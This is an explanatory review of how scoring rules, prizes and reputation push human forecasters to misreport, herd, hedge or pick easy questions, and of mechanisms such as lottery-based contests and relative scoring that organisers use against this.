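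The reports in the ten-person example still average 70%, although nobody reported what she believed. Gamed forecasts can therefore still be useful to someone who combines them. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer that, in one standard model, the simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can use honest reports.

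### Gambling on basketball

The best-documented case of contestants playing for rank is Kaggle's annual contest on the American college basketball tournament. Entrants submit a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and Kaggle scores the games that take place. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017. He told Kaggle, in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, that he had "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then optimized his entry against both. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, he beat more than 440 competitors, acknowledged that luck plays a big role, and described his goal as maximizing that luck.

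In *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, Michael Lopez, who won the 2014 contest with a partner, estimates that giving a single first-round upset a probability of 100% would have raised the pair's chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. The contest then used the logarithmic score. A contestant who honestly gives an upset a 5% chance receives a penalty of about 3 if it happens, while one who gives it 100% receives none. If the favourite wins, the second contestant's entry is ruined, but she loses no more money by finishing last than by finishing fiftieth.

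Lopez describes a team that finished third in 2016 by picking upsets, then finished in the bottom 15 in each of the next two years using the same approach. In a talk about a team that finished 79th of 341, Arfa (2015) advised future entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting a few games by hand. He said that most of the top and bottom teams had done this.

Contestants can gamble more safely when they submit more than one entry. In 2014 one contestant submitted the same forecasts several times under different names, changing one upset in each. One of those upsets, Mercer's defeat of Duke, happened, and he ranked ahead of Lopez and his partner until Kaggle disqualified him. The rules at the time allowed everyone two entries. Lopez and his partner used theirs to submit the same model twice, giving one side of the draw a 100% chance of winning the final in the first entry and the other side a 100%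 chance in the second, so one entry was certain to forecast the last game perfectly. Lopez estimated from simulations that this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest, though he also called the strategy disingenuous.

Other contestants refuse to gamble. Lopez and his partner decided against picking upsets even though they knew this lowered their chances of winning. *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026) reports that LaRock finished 21st out of 3,485 entries in the 2026 contest, which used the Brier score, without adjusting his model's output. He had been tempted to lower a favourite's 93% because upsets happen, but worked out that any such change would make his score worse on average. That is correct if the model's probabilities are right, but a contestant who wanted only to come first would need to calculate how the change affected the chance of coming first.

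These accounts show that some contestants exaggerate deliberately and that some of them win. They come from a handful of people, mostly successful ones, so they are poor evidence of how many entrants exaggerate or by how much. All of them concern people who built statistical models, and it is still unclear whether AI systems competing on their own would learn to do the same.

### Hedging to protect a lead

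A natural remedy is to ask more questions. The forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* argues that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions, and many researchers have assumed that the distortion disappears with enough of them. Aldous, for example, wrote that it is best to be honest "in the long run", but he was discussing a contestant's expected score. At the end of the same article, he conceded that someone who only wants to win should not report truthfully.

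Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, showed that the general assumption is false, using a contestant who is much better than everyone else. On every question she knows which of the two outcomes is more likely, and gives it a 90% chance. Her rivals have no information and report 50% throughout, which earns them a Brier score of 0.25 per question. If a fraction f of the questions go her way, honest reports give her an average penalty of

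0.1² × f + 0.9² × (1 − f) = 0.81 − 0.8f

She beats her rivals if this is below 0.25, which requires more than 70% of the questions to go her way. If she reports 70% instead of 90%, her average penalty is

0.3² × f + 0.7² × (1 − f) = 0.49 − 0.4f

and she needs only 60%. Hedging raises her expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.13 per question. She can afford that because she is so far ahead, and in return she is safer against a run of bad luck.

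Hedging never makes her lose a contest she would have won by reporting honestly. If at least 70% of the questions go her way, her hedged reports beat everybody. If fewer do, they still score better than honest ones would have. Against rivals who report exactly 50%, she could do even better by reporting 51%, because she would then need only 50.5% of the questions to go her way. Monroe and colleagues use the halfway point because it also works if the rivals stray slightly from 50%. They proved that a contest like this has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest, however many questions the organiser asks.

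The gain from hedging, though, soon becomes tiny as the number of questions grows. With ten questions, the honest forecaster wins outright 93% of the time and the hedger 99%. With twenty, the figures are 98.9% and 99.96%. With a hundred, the honest forecaster fails to win outright fewer than three times in a hundred million contests. Hedging still distorts the forecast by 20 percentage points on every question. The theorem assumes that the forecaster cares only about winning, but a very slight preference for honesty, or for avoiding the calculation, would make her report 90%.

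Her rivals have more to gain from misreporting. A contestant who expects to lose wants her score to vary more, for the same reason that the leader wants hers to vary less. Monroe and colleagues solved the case of one question and two contestants, one who knows that an outcome has a 90% chance and one who knows nothing. The uninformed contestant tosses a coin to choose between reporting 0% and 100%, and the informed one reports 100% for the more likely outcome. The uninformed contestant then wins 30% of the time, compared with 10% if both reported honestly. In the solution for two questions, the informed contestant switches at random between hedging and exaggerating. Monroe and colleagues leave open the equilibrium for more than two questions.

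### When two rivals stay nearly honest

Honesty is a better strategy in a close contest. If the rest of the contest is very uncertain compared with what one question out of many can add, a contestant's chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with her score on that question. This makes her reward nearly proportional to her score, so she has little to gain by misreporting.

Monroe and colleagues turned this into a limit on how far she will misreport. Let β be the slope of the straight line and ε the furthest that her true chance of winning departs from it. Misreporting by an amount d costs her βd² along the line and can gain her at most 2ε from the departures, so she never misreports by more than

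√(2ε/β)

If the slope is 0.1 and the departures are at most 0.0005, for example, she stays within ten percentage points of her belief.

For two rivals, the result holds under three conditions. The difference between their scores must vary smoothly, so that exact ties have zero probability. That difference must also be uncertain enough whatever the rivals report, and each rival must believe that her chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. The limit on misreporting is then inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes sixteen times as many questions.

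Adding questions helps only while the two forecasters still regard each other as serious competition. If one is slightly better than the other, a long contest will make her victory nearly certain, and both will again have reasons to misreport.

A real contest usually has a group of good forecasters and a long tail of weaker ones. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that even the good ones will exaggerate, because each has to beat the best score among all the others, not just one equal rival. They suggest that organisers reveal less on leaderboards during a contest, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. They also suggest dropping the low scorers and then choosing the winner at random, with better chances for better totals.

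An organiser who only wants to find a good forecaster may not mind the distortion. Monroe and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that with enough questions the best forecaster still wins with high probability in some equilibrium, even though the forecasts are far from honest. They also note that contestants who spend time on strategy have less time for forecasting. The distortion is a more serious problem for anyone who needs the probabilities themselves, as in a tournament on geopolitical risks.

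### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A deterministic rule is one that always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes.

The proof is a counting argument. With one yes-or-no question and the other contestants' reports fixed, a contestant's report can lead to only four results: she always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it does not. But she can report infinitely many probabilities. Among any five different reports, at least two give the same result. If her true belief is one of those two, she does just as well by reporting the other. With more questions, the number of possible results grows but remains finite, so the argument still works.

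The theorem shows only that honesty must sometimes tie with another report, which need not be better or far from the truth. For example, a contest that gave the prize to the tallest entrant would satisfy the theorem without giving anybody a reason to lie. The practical problem comes from the usual rule of rewarding the best total score, under which an entrant can do much better by misreporting than by being honest.

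A random draw gets round the theorem because a contestant's chance of winning can change continuously with her report. Witkowski and colleagues call their version the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one question and n contestants, it works as follows:

1. Everyone reports a probability, and the organiser waits for the outcome.
2. The organiser gives each contestant a score of 1 minus her Brier score, so that higher is better.
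3. Each contestant starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organiser adds 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others.
4. The organiser draws the winner using those chances.

The comparison with the others' average comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments. Comparing scores this way makes the chances add up to 1, and none can be negative because the scores lie between 0 and 1. A contestant's report affects her chance only through her own proper score, so she maximizes her chance by reporting what she believes.

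In the example, the forecaster believes the event is 80% likely and competes against a report of 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, her chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not, or 50.5% overall when weighted by her belief. If she reports 95%, the two chances are about 50.4% and 45.4%, or 49.4% overall. Exaggerating therefore lowers her chance of winning, whereas under the usual rule exaggerating raised it from 20% to 80%.

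Dividing each contestant's score by the sum of all the scores would be simpler, but it restores the incentive to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes 50% and faces a rival who reports 100%. An honest report gives her about a 71% chance of winning, and a report of 80% gives her about 74%. This happens because the sum of the scores depends on the outcome. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and she wins for certain with either report, so she loses nothing by moving towards 100%.

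Like payment in lottery tickets, ELF works for contestants who dislike risk. Honest reporting remains a contestant's best strategy even if she suspects that her rivals know something she does not. ELF cannot use the logarithmic score, though, because that score's unlimited penalty would lead to negative chances of winning.

The drawback is that the winner is nearly random. In the example, a forecaster whose belief is exactly right beats one who is off by ten percentage points only 50.5% of the time. In a field of n contestants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so someone who predicts perfectly against 99 others has at most a 2% chance of the prize. Asking more questions does not raise that limit if the organiser averages the chances from each question. Witkowski and colleagues showed that for two forecasters and one question, no contest in which honesty is strictly the best strategy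 picks the better forecaster more often than this one does, as long as it treats the contestants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and never favours the less accurate one.

With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This method, called I-ELF, picks the most accurate forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of independent questions grows, but it can require a very large number of questions. If every question resembles the example and the 80% forecaster is right, she needs about 27,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning more lotteries than her rival. If both forecasters reported honestly and the organiser added up their Brier scores instead, about 170 would be enough. When the better forecaster's average Brier score is lower by 0.1 instead of 0.01, I-ELF needs only about 270 questions.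 Contests with more forecasters need more questions, because each forecaster wins a smaller share of the lotteries.

I-ELF also requires contestants to regard the questions as unrelated, so that learning the outcome of one, or what others reported on it, would not change their beliefs about the rest. Otherwise the weighting problem from unequal rewards returns, because winning one more lottery matters only if the rest of the contest is close. If a contestant thinks a close contest is more likely when a certain event happens, she cares more about her score in that case and gains by overstating the event's probability. Several questions about the same election could easily be linked in this way. The organiser must also wait until all the predictions are in before drawing any winners, or contestants will know who is ahead.

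Organisers have practical reasons to prefer a single prize for the best score. Witkowski and colleagues point out that Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings would probably have attracted much less attention without its $1,000,000 prize, and that paying one winner is cheaper than paying everyone. A lottery keeps the single prize, but the organiser may have to tell the contestant with the best score that she lost the draw. According to Monroe and colleagues, giving the prize to the contestant with the highest total score was still the most popular method in 2024.

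Metaculus takes a middle course by dividing its prize money in proportion to the square of each contestant's total score. If a total averages M with a standard deviation of s, its square averages M² + s², so making the total more variable still raises the expected prize somewhat. As the number of independent questions increases, a skilled forecaster's M² grows much faster than her s², so she has little reason to gamble. A contestant with no advantage has an M close to zero, so nearly all of her expected prize comes from s².

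## Careers built on reputation: following the crowd or standing apart

Most professional forecasters are rewarded through their reputation rather than by an agreed scoring rule. Stock analysts, banks' chief economists and polling firms predict in public, and employers and clients judge their skill by comparing what they predicted with what happened. Forecasters therefore have to guess how employers and clients will interpret each forecast, which depends partly on what everyone else predicted.

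Under an intuitive test from Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she finds that they decided against it. She may drop it because she thinks the others know something, in which case changing her mind is honest, or only because disagreeing looks bad. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 40% chance, learns that the consensus is 70%, and concludes that the true figure is about 55%. If she then reports 65%, 15 points of her move are honest updating and 10 are herding to avoid looking bad. An outsider sees only the 65%, so this kind of herding is hard to prove from published forecasts.

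### Why a forecaster might follow the crowd

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore substantive information of their own, because they care about their reputations in the labour market. Applied to forecasters, their model has five premises:

1. Some forecasters are skilled and some are not, and neither they nor their audience know who is which.
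2. Each receives private evidence, which is informative if she is skilled and noise if she is not.
3. They speak in turn, and the later ones hear the earlier ones.
4. The audience judges each forecaster by the predictions and the outcome, and she cares only about that judgment.
5. Skilled forecasters tend to make the same mistakes, while unskilled forecasters' mistakes are unrelated.

The fifth premise gives a forecaster a reason to want company. Take an extreme case in which half of all forecasters are skilled, their evidence is right 80% of the time, and any two skilled forecasters receive the same evidence. Growth and recession are equally likely. The first forecaster predicts growth, but the second one's evidence points to a recession. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second forecaster thinks that either outcome has a 50% chance. If the audience takes predictions at face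 value, it will put the chance that she is skilled at:

| Her prediction | If she is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, like the first forecaster | 65% | 46% |
| Recession | 53% | 13% |

The second forecaster expects a reputation of about 56% if she repeats the first prediction and 33% if she contradicts it. Skilled forecasters never disagree in this example, so a disagreement shows that at least one forecaster is unskilled. When both forecasters are wrong, the audience can blame bad luck that would have fooled any skilled forecaster.

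Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that herding does not usually require the fifth premise. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a forecaster's evidence alone reveals nothing about her skill. In the symmetric version of the model, that is true only if the two outcomes start out exactly equally likely. In that case, the second forecaster in the example would be indifferent between the two predictions if mistakes were unrelated, and correlated mistakes lead her to copy. But she can also be led to copy if one outcome starts out slightly more likely than the other.

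For example, suppose there is no correlation and everybody starts with a 60% chance of growth. A client is considering a project that earns $1 million if the economy grows and loses $2 million if it does not, so he should invest only if the chance of growth is above two thirds. The first forecaster predicts growth, which raises the chance to 74%. The second forecaster's evidence points to a recession. Her evidence is weak, because she does not know whether she is skilled and it is right only 65% of the time on average. Still, it brings the chance of growth back to 60%, so the client should not invest.

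The audience will believe there is a 62% chance that the forecaster is skilled if her prediction comes true, and a 29% chance if it does not. Her expected reputation is therefore 48% if she predicts growth and 42% if she predicts a recession. So she repeats the consensus and predicts growth, and the client goes ahead with a project that loses $200,000 on average. She would have needed evidence that is right more than 74% of the time to predict a recession.

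An audience that understands the second forecaster's incentives learns nothing from her prediction, so her reputation doesn't change. Each later forecaster then faces the same choice. If ten forecasters in a row predict growth, a client who thinks they spoke independently will estimate the chance of growth at 99.9%, when it is still 74%.

The second forecaster predicted the outcome she thought more likely, so a record of yes-or-no predictions would not show that she had withheld anything. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare this kind of herding with "statistical herding", in which people investing their own money copy their predecessors because the earlier choices outweigh their own evidence. The two kinds can produce identical behaviour, but they differ here because somebody investing his own money would have acted on the 60%.

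### Why she might stand apart

The incentive to follow the crowd can reverse if forecasters know how good they are. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, describes a 2004 model by Levy in which an expert may contradict public information to appear skilled, because people with more precise private evidence have more reason to contradict it.

In the growth example, suppose each forecaster knows whether she is skilled, and the public chance of growth is 74%. A skilled forecaster with contrary evidence puts it at 41% and honestly predicts a recession. An unskilled forecaster has learned nothing and should always predict growth. But if all unskilled forecasters did that, anyone who predicted a recession would prove she was skilled, even if she turned out to be wrong. Some unskilled forecasters would therefore predict recessions too. By the same arithmetic as before, the advantage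 disappears once they do so about a third of the time, when either prediction gives them an expected reputation of 46%.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) separates two kinds of pressure. In one, an audience infers the forecaster's skill; in the other, she competes in a contest that only the closest forecast wins. To illustrate the first, suppose growth is usually 2% and a forecaster's private evidence suggests 4%. If she trusts both figures equally, her honest forecast is 3%. An audience that expects honesty will infer that her evidence suggested 4%, and later judge her by how close that was to actual growth. Because she expects growth of 3%, she wants the audience to think her evidence suggested 3%. She can do this by forecasting 2.5%, the midpoint of 2% and 3%, which is closer to the usual figure than her honest forecast.

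An audience that knows about this shading will correct for it. Forecasts then become vaguer, because the audience can believe "somewhat above average" but not a precise number. A winner-take-all contest creates the opposite incentive. Many rivals will forecast near 2%, so a forecaster who moves further away is less likely to be close but has fewer people to beat if she is.

Careers often combine incentives to follow the crowd and to stand apart. An analyst, for example, has to convince her employer that she is competent and also competes for a place in an annual ranking.

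### Analysts and economists

Stock analysts have been useful for testing these theories because they publish forecasts under their own names and researchers can see who loses a job. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate earnings forecasts. At equal accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts deviated less from the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised their forecasts more often.

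The comparison of equally accurate analysts is the most telling result, because it suggests that employers punished new analysts for departing from the consensus and not just for being wrong. It is less clear that new analysts stayed near the consensus to avoid this punishment. Somebody who has just started to follow a company knows less about it and should give more weight to other people's forecasts, even if their job is not at risk. An analyst who forecasts late has also had more time to see the same public information as everyone else.

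Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed more industries. This fits equally well with the idea that a secure reputation lets people speak freely and the idea that better-informed analysts have more to say.

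*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* goes further towards separating the two explanations. It examines how the difference between analysts who won an award and runners-up of similar ability changed after the award. Winning improves an analyst's reputation but is unlikely to immediately improve her knowledge of the companies she follows. The results were broadly consistent with the paper's model, in which people with high reputations herd less. An award might still bring better access to company managers, so the design reduces the problem of unequal information but doesn't fully remove it.

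Analysts also behave like contestants, who take more risks when they are behind. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang used data from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind partway through a ranking period were more likely to become bolder than those who were ahead. The effect was stronger near the end of the period and among inexperienced analysts. This is consistent with the earlier finding that inexperienced analysts stay near the consensus, because that finding concerns how far they usually are from it, not how they change after falling behind.

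Whether a forecast is above or below the consensus also affects an analyst's career, but all of these tests measure independence only by distance from the consensus. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a high-status brokerage. They also found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. When an analyst's own firm had underwritten the stock, career success depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. Two analysts equally far from the consensus, one above it and one below, could therefore expect different treatment for reasons unrelated to judgments of their skill.

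Economists can study the effect of reputation by comparing forecasts published under a name with anonymous ones. Owen Lamont (2002) studied named forecasters surveyed by *Business Week* and found that, as they became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. Tom Stark (1997) looked for the same pattern in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents are anonymous, and did not find it. The contrast suggests that reputation matters, since anonymous forecasters have none to gain or lose. But the two surveys had different respondents and collected forecasts in different ways.

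Anonymous forecasts may also be a poor benchmark because they may be the same as the public ones. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, quote a survey of the field reporting that forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys the forecasts they have already prepared for the public. Deb, Pai and Said take this as a hint that the public forecasts are honest. It could also mean that forecasters do not bother to prepare an honest version, in which case comparing the two would understate the effect of reputation.

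### Polls that agree too closely

Following the crowd is easier to detect in opinion polls than in earnings forecasts, because random sampling alone should make polls differ by a predictable amount. If a race is tied and each polling firm questions a random sample of 800 voters, the standard error of the lead is about 3.5 percentage points. Only about 52% of honestly reported polls should then show a lead of less than 2.5 points. The probability that at least 18 out of 20 would do so by chance is roughly 1 in 2,600.

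A polling firm can make its polls agree with other firms' polls by adjusting an unusual result towards the average or by not releasing it. The motive is strongest near an election, when every firm's last poll will be compared with the result, because a firm that misses shares the blame only if the others miss too.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, many polls in the seven swing states showed the candidates nearly tied, and the statistician Nate Silver argued that far too many results were close for the polls to be independent. Donald Trump then won all seven states. His victory does not show whether Silver was right, because honest polls can all miss in the same direction if Trump's supporters are harder to reach.

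Statistical adjustment is a better innocent explanation. Many firms weight their samples so that respondents' votes in the previous election match the actual result. If 95% of voters stick with the same party, and the last election was also tied, this weighting cuts the standard error of the lead from 3.5 points to about 1.5, and about 90% of honest polls will show a lead of less than 2.5 points. We should then expect 18 close results out of 20, even if no firm had looked at another's poll.

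Pollster ratings such as Nate Silver's penalize firms whose results are closer to the average of other polls than sampling error should allow. Without a penalty, a firm could get a good accuracy rating by copying the average, which is usually more accurate than any single poll. But if the rating assumes simple random sampling, it will also penalize a firm whose polls vary less because of legitimate weighting. A fair test would compare how much each firm's polls vary with how much they should vary under its own method. This would require the firm to publish its method before the results come in.

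### Judging one prediction at the right time

An evaluator can choose a test that gives the forecaster less reason to distort, instead of trying to detect herding afterwards. Deb, Pai and Said consider a politician who wants to hire an election forecaster and watches a candidate during the current campaign. The candidate receives a new piece of private evidence in each period, and a good forecaster's evidence is right more often than a bad one's. Every candidate wants the job, and the politician decides after the election whether to hire the one being watched.

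If the politician could see each job candidate's evidence, she would consider its consistency as well as its accuracy. Better evidence points the same way more often, and a late event such as bad weather can change the result, so she might even hire somebody whose evidence had consistently pointed to the wrong winner. But she sees only what the candidates tell her. If she rewards consistency, any candidate can repeat their first prediction and hide later evidence against it.

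Deb and colleagues proved that the best deterministic (non-random) test uses a single prediction. The politician picks a date, asks the job candidate who is more likely to win, and hires them if the answer turns out to be right. She ignores everything they say before or after.

As in the proof by Witkowski and colleagues about contest winners, a candidate's reports can get her hired always, never, or only if one particular side wins. If some sequence of reports guaranteed the job, everyone would submit it. So if the decision depends on the reports at all, the candidate is in effect betting on one side, and she will choose the side she thinks is more likely to win. Even an elaborate test that keeps the good forecaster honest is therefore equivalent to asking her for a single prediction of which side will win.

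The date when forecasts are compared matters because bad forecasters eventually catch up. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one, and no late events change who wins the election. After one piece of evidence, good forecasters predict the winner 80% of the time and bad ones 60%. After five pieces, the figures are 94% and 68%, which is the widest gap. After 101, they are almost 100% and 98%, so an evaluator who waits that long to compare forecasts will learn very little about who knew the answer first.

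Even at the best date, one prediction is weak evidence. If half the forecasters being tested are good, 58% of those who pass will be good. Asking about many separate elections would give stronger evidence, but the model covers only one election and one forecaster, with no published consensus. In practice, a bad forecaster could pass by copying a good one, so the evaluator would want sealed predictions from all the forecasters on the same date.

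Deb and colleagues found that the politician does equally well even if she cannot commit to the test in advance. The result also holds for much more general kinds of evidence, as long as the outcome is yes or no. A more complicated test can be better if the campaign is long enough and she is willing to hire partly at random.

### Showing forecasters each other's work

Sealing first predictions leaves open what should happen when forecasters can revise them. Lukyanov models two experts who each make a forecast, receive new evidence and forecast again. Each knows whether she is more or less able. A platform may show one of them the other's first forecast before she revises. The decision maker sees all four forecasts, and once the outcome is known, the audience judges each expert's ability from her record.

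In one of Lukyanov's examples, 40% of experts are more able. Their first piece of evidence is right 82.5% of the time and their second 95%, compared with 55% and 62.5% for less able experts. The model's formulas give an expert's reputation when the audience expects everyone to follow the second piece of evidence. If her first forecast was right, the audience is 60% sure that she is more able when she repeats it and 12% sure when she abandons it. If her first forecast was wrong, the audience is 28% sure when she revises it and 3% sure when she repeats it. Wrongly changing her forecast therefore lowers her reputation by about 49 points, while wrongly repeating it lowers her reputation by about 25.

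When a less able expert's two pieces of evidence conflict, she thinks her first forecast had only a 42% chance of being right, but repeating it would still raise her expected reputation by about six points. Repetition becomes less impressive as the audience comes to expect some stubbornness, and in the model's informative equilibrium she repeats her first forecast a little under a quarter of the time.

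A forecaster becomes more stubborn when she learns that a colleague agreed with her first forecast. Her confidence in it rises to 59%, and she now repeats it more than half the time when her new evidence conflicts with it. Her final forecast is a reasonable guess, but the decision maker already has the colleague's forecast. He needed her new evidence, and her final forecast does not reveal it.

Lukyanov proves that, for a range of examples including this one, the platform gets the most accurate decisions by showing some agreements and no disagreements before the revision. In this example, it should show about 71% of agreements. An expert who hears nothing then has reason to suspect that her colleague disagreed, which is just enough to make even a less able expert follow conflicting evidence. If the platform showed every agreement, an expert who heard nothing would know that her colleague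 disagreed, and more experts would get the confirmation that makes them stubborn. With two colleagues, the platform can avoid choosing at random which agreements to show by sending a confirmation only when both agree with her.

The gains are small. In the example, the best rule produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything. Which rule is best depends on what the forecasts are for. If missing an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, showing nothing is better than the rule that maximizes accuracy. The comparison also assumes that the first forecasts are informative. The model has another equilibrium in which everybody forecasts at random, the audience learns nothing about anyone, and the feedback rule makes no difference.

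Lukyanov shows that a small direct reward for a correct final forecast eliminates the equilibrium with random forecasts, but can leave one in which both experts always repeat their first forecasts. Selective feedback can still improve on full disclosure when such a reward is added.

In the example, a small reward would not make a less able expert always revise her forecast when she has heard nothing about her colleague's. Following the new evidence raises her chance of being right by only 15 percentage points, from 42% to 58%, so the reward would have to be worth as much to her as 40 points of reputation. Once she knows that her colleague agrees with her first forecast, the same reward encourages her to repeat it, because it is now more likely to be right than a revised one. The scheme rewards the best final answer, even when the decision maker would learn more from her new evidence.

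## Choosing easy questions

A forecaster who always reports what she believes can still improve her average score by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose Ann forecasts only events that have a 60% chance of happening, and correctly gives each one 60%. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Carl forecasts only events that have a 95% chance, but gives each one 85%. His expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.1² = 0.0575. An employer who compares only their average scores would hire Carl, even though Ann's forecasts were as good as possible for her events and Carl's were too low.

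Sempere and Lawsen worked out which questions a forecaster should skip if she wants the lowest possible average penalty. If her average so far is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, she should answer only when she puts the chance below 20% or above 80%. Even if she knows that an event has exactly a 30% chance, she should skip it, because an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21. Any forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen her average whatever happens, because its penalty will be more than 0.4², which is also 0.16. A forecast of 45%, for example, has a penalty of at least 0.2025.

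The rule gets stricter as she follows it. Once her average has fallen to 0.09, she should refuse every question to which she would give a probability between 10% and 90%. If she keeps following the rule, she will end up answering only questions that few people need answered.

### Easy questions and questions with an edge

A question is easy if anyone who looks into it will be nearly certain of the answer. A forecaster has an edge on a question if she expects a better score than the crowd. If the crowd gives a probability of c and she correctly believes it is p, her edge under the Brier score is (c − p)², as in the rain example.

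Measured this way, Ann is the better forecaster. If the crowd gives her events a 50% chance, her edge is 0.01 per question. If the crowd knows that Carl's events have a 95% chance, his edge is −0.01.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularized the word "superforecaster", advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to make a difference. Sempere and Lawsen object that people who need answers to particular questions gain nothing from a forecaster's skill at finding easier ones. This is a fair criticism of Carl's choice of questions, but less so of a specialist's. A forecaster who knows Kenyan politics and answers only questions about Kenya is working where she can improve forecasts most. Her record is then good evidence of how accurate her next forecast on Kenya will be, but weak evidence for a country she hasn't forecast before, such as Korea.

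### Scoring against the crowd

Relative scores are the usual remedy, because they remove the reward for predicting near-certainties. If a forecaster and the crowd both say 99%, she gains nothing. Ben Roesch is a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open. In a reply to the forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, he defended relative scores, arguing that they encourage people to answer the questions on which they can improve the crowd's forecast, which is what the platform wants.

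They also encourage people to look for neglected questions. On a popular question where the crowd says 65% and the true chance is 70%, a forecaster's edge is at most 0.0025. Suppose a handful of people forecast 50% on another question and then forgot about it, and yesterday's news raised the chance to 90%. Anyone who reads the news has an edge of 0.16, 64 times as large. Correcting the neglected forecast is useful, but a record built on such corrections partly measures how little competition the forecaster had. Questions with few forecasters are also the easiest to rig. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could open puppet accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on the questions she answers herself.

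A relative score may give a forecaster almost no reward for correcting an important forecast. Sempere gave the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and the true chance is practically zero, the difference matters to the people downstream, but correcting it improves the forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0009 (0.0018 on the doubled scale that Good Judgment Open uses). Moving from 50% to a correct 60% on an ordinary question is worth about eleven times as much.

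This problem depends heavily on the choice of score. If the dam's true chance of failing is 0.1%, correcting the crowd's 3% has an expected value of 0.026 under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.020 for the correction from 50% to 60%, so forecasters have more to gain from the dam question. Another option, which Sempere had tried in experiments on a different platform, is to multiply the scores on important questions. Forecasters then choose questions with high multipliers, so somebody has to set the multipliers well, and luck on a few heavily weighted questions can decide the ranking.

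### Averages and totals

An organiser who uses relative scores must also decide whether to average them or add them up. Suppose a forecaster has answered ten questions with an edge of 0.03 on each, and finds an eleventh on which her edge would be 0.02. Answering it would improve the crowd's forecast but lower her average edge to about 0.029, so she should skip the question if she wants the best average. Sempere and Lawsen proved that, in general, a forecaster with this aim should answer only if she expects to beat her own average.

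Adding up the scores solves this, since her total would rise from 0.30 to 0.32. But a total also rewards answering more questions. Somebody who beats the crowd by only 0.002 on each of 200 questions would total 0.40 and rank above her.

Under the points system that Metaculus used in 2021, forecasters usually lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two critics, himself among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community's median forecast. The critics also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. Copying also does some harm to the crowd's forecast, because people who copy it on hundreds of questions seldom go back to update, and their old forecasts keep the average from moving when new information arrives.

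Roesch replied that copying is pointless under relative scores because it gives the same result as not answering. Sempere and Lawsen, however, proved that copying the average forecast is always at least as good as leaving the question blank. Both claims can be right because they assume different benchmarks. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, and a fourth copies the 70%. Whatever happens, the copier gets exactly zero if the organiser subtracts the *median* of the three Brier scores, but gains 0.0067 if the organiser subtracts their *average*. The gain arises because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average forecast but not in the average score.

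Good Judgment Open now scores forecasters against the median, so copying the median forecast earns no points. Metaculus no longer gives points just for taking part, but its Peer score compares each forecaster with the average score of the others, so copying the crowd still earns a few points. For example, if two rivals forecast 60% and 80%, someone who knows nothing about the question and reports 70% gets about 1 point if the event happens and 6 if it does not.

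A total of relative scores can also depend on very few questions. Lewis (2020), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, concluded that every natural way of comparing forecasters on Good Judgment Open is open to distortion or gaming. His rank on different sets of questions had varied from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile. His best result came from about a dozen questions. On many of them he had said about 20% when the crowd said 40%, and none of those events happened. Even if he was right to be lower than the crowd, he was lucky that none did. In his worst set he beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events, but one bad forecast on a question with a middling probability outweighed those gains.

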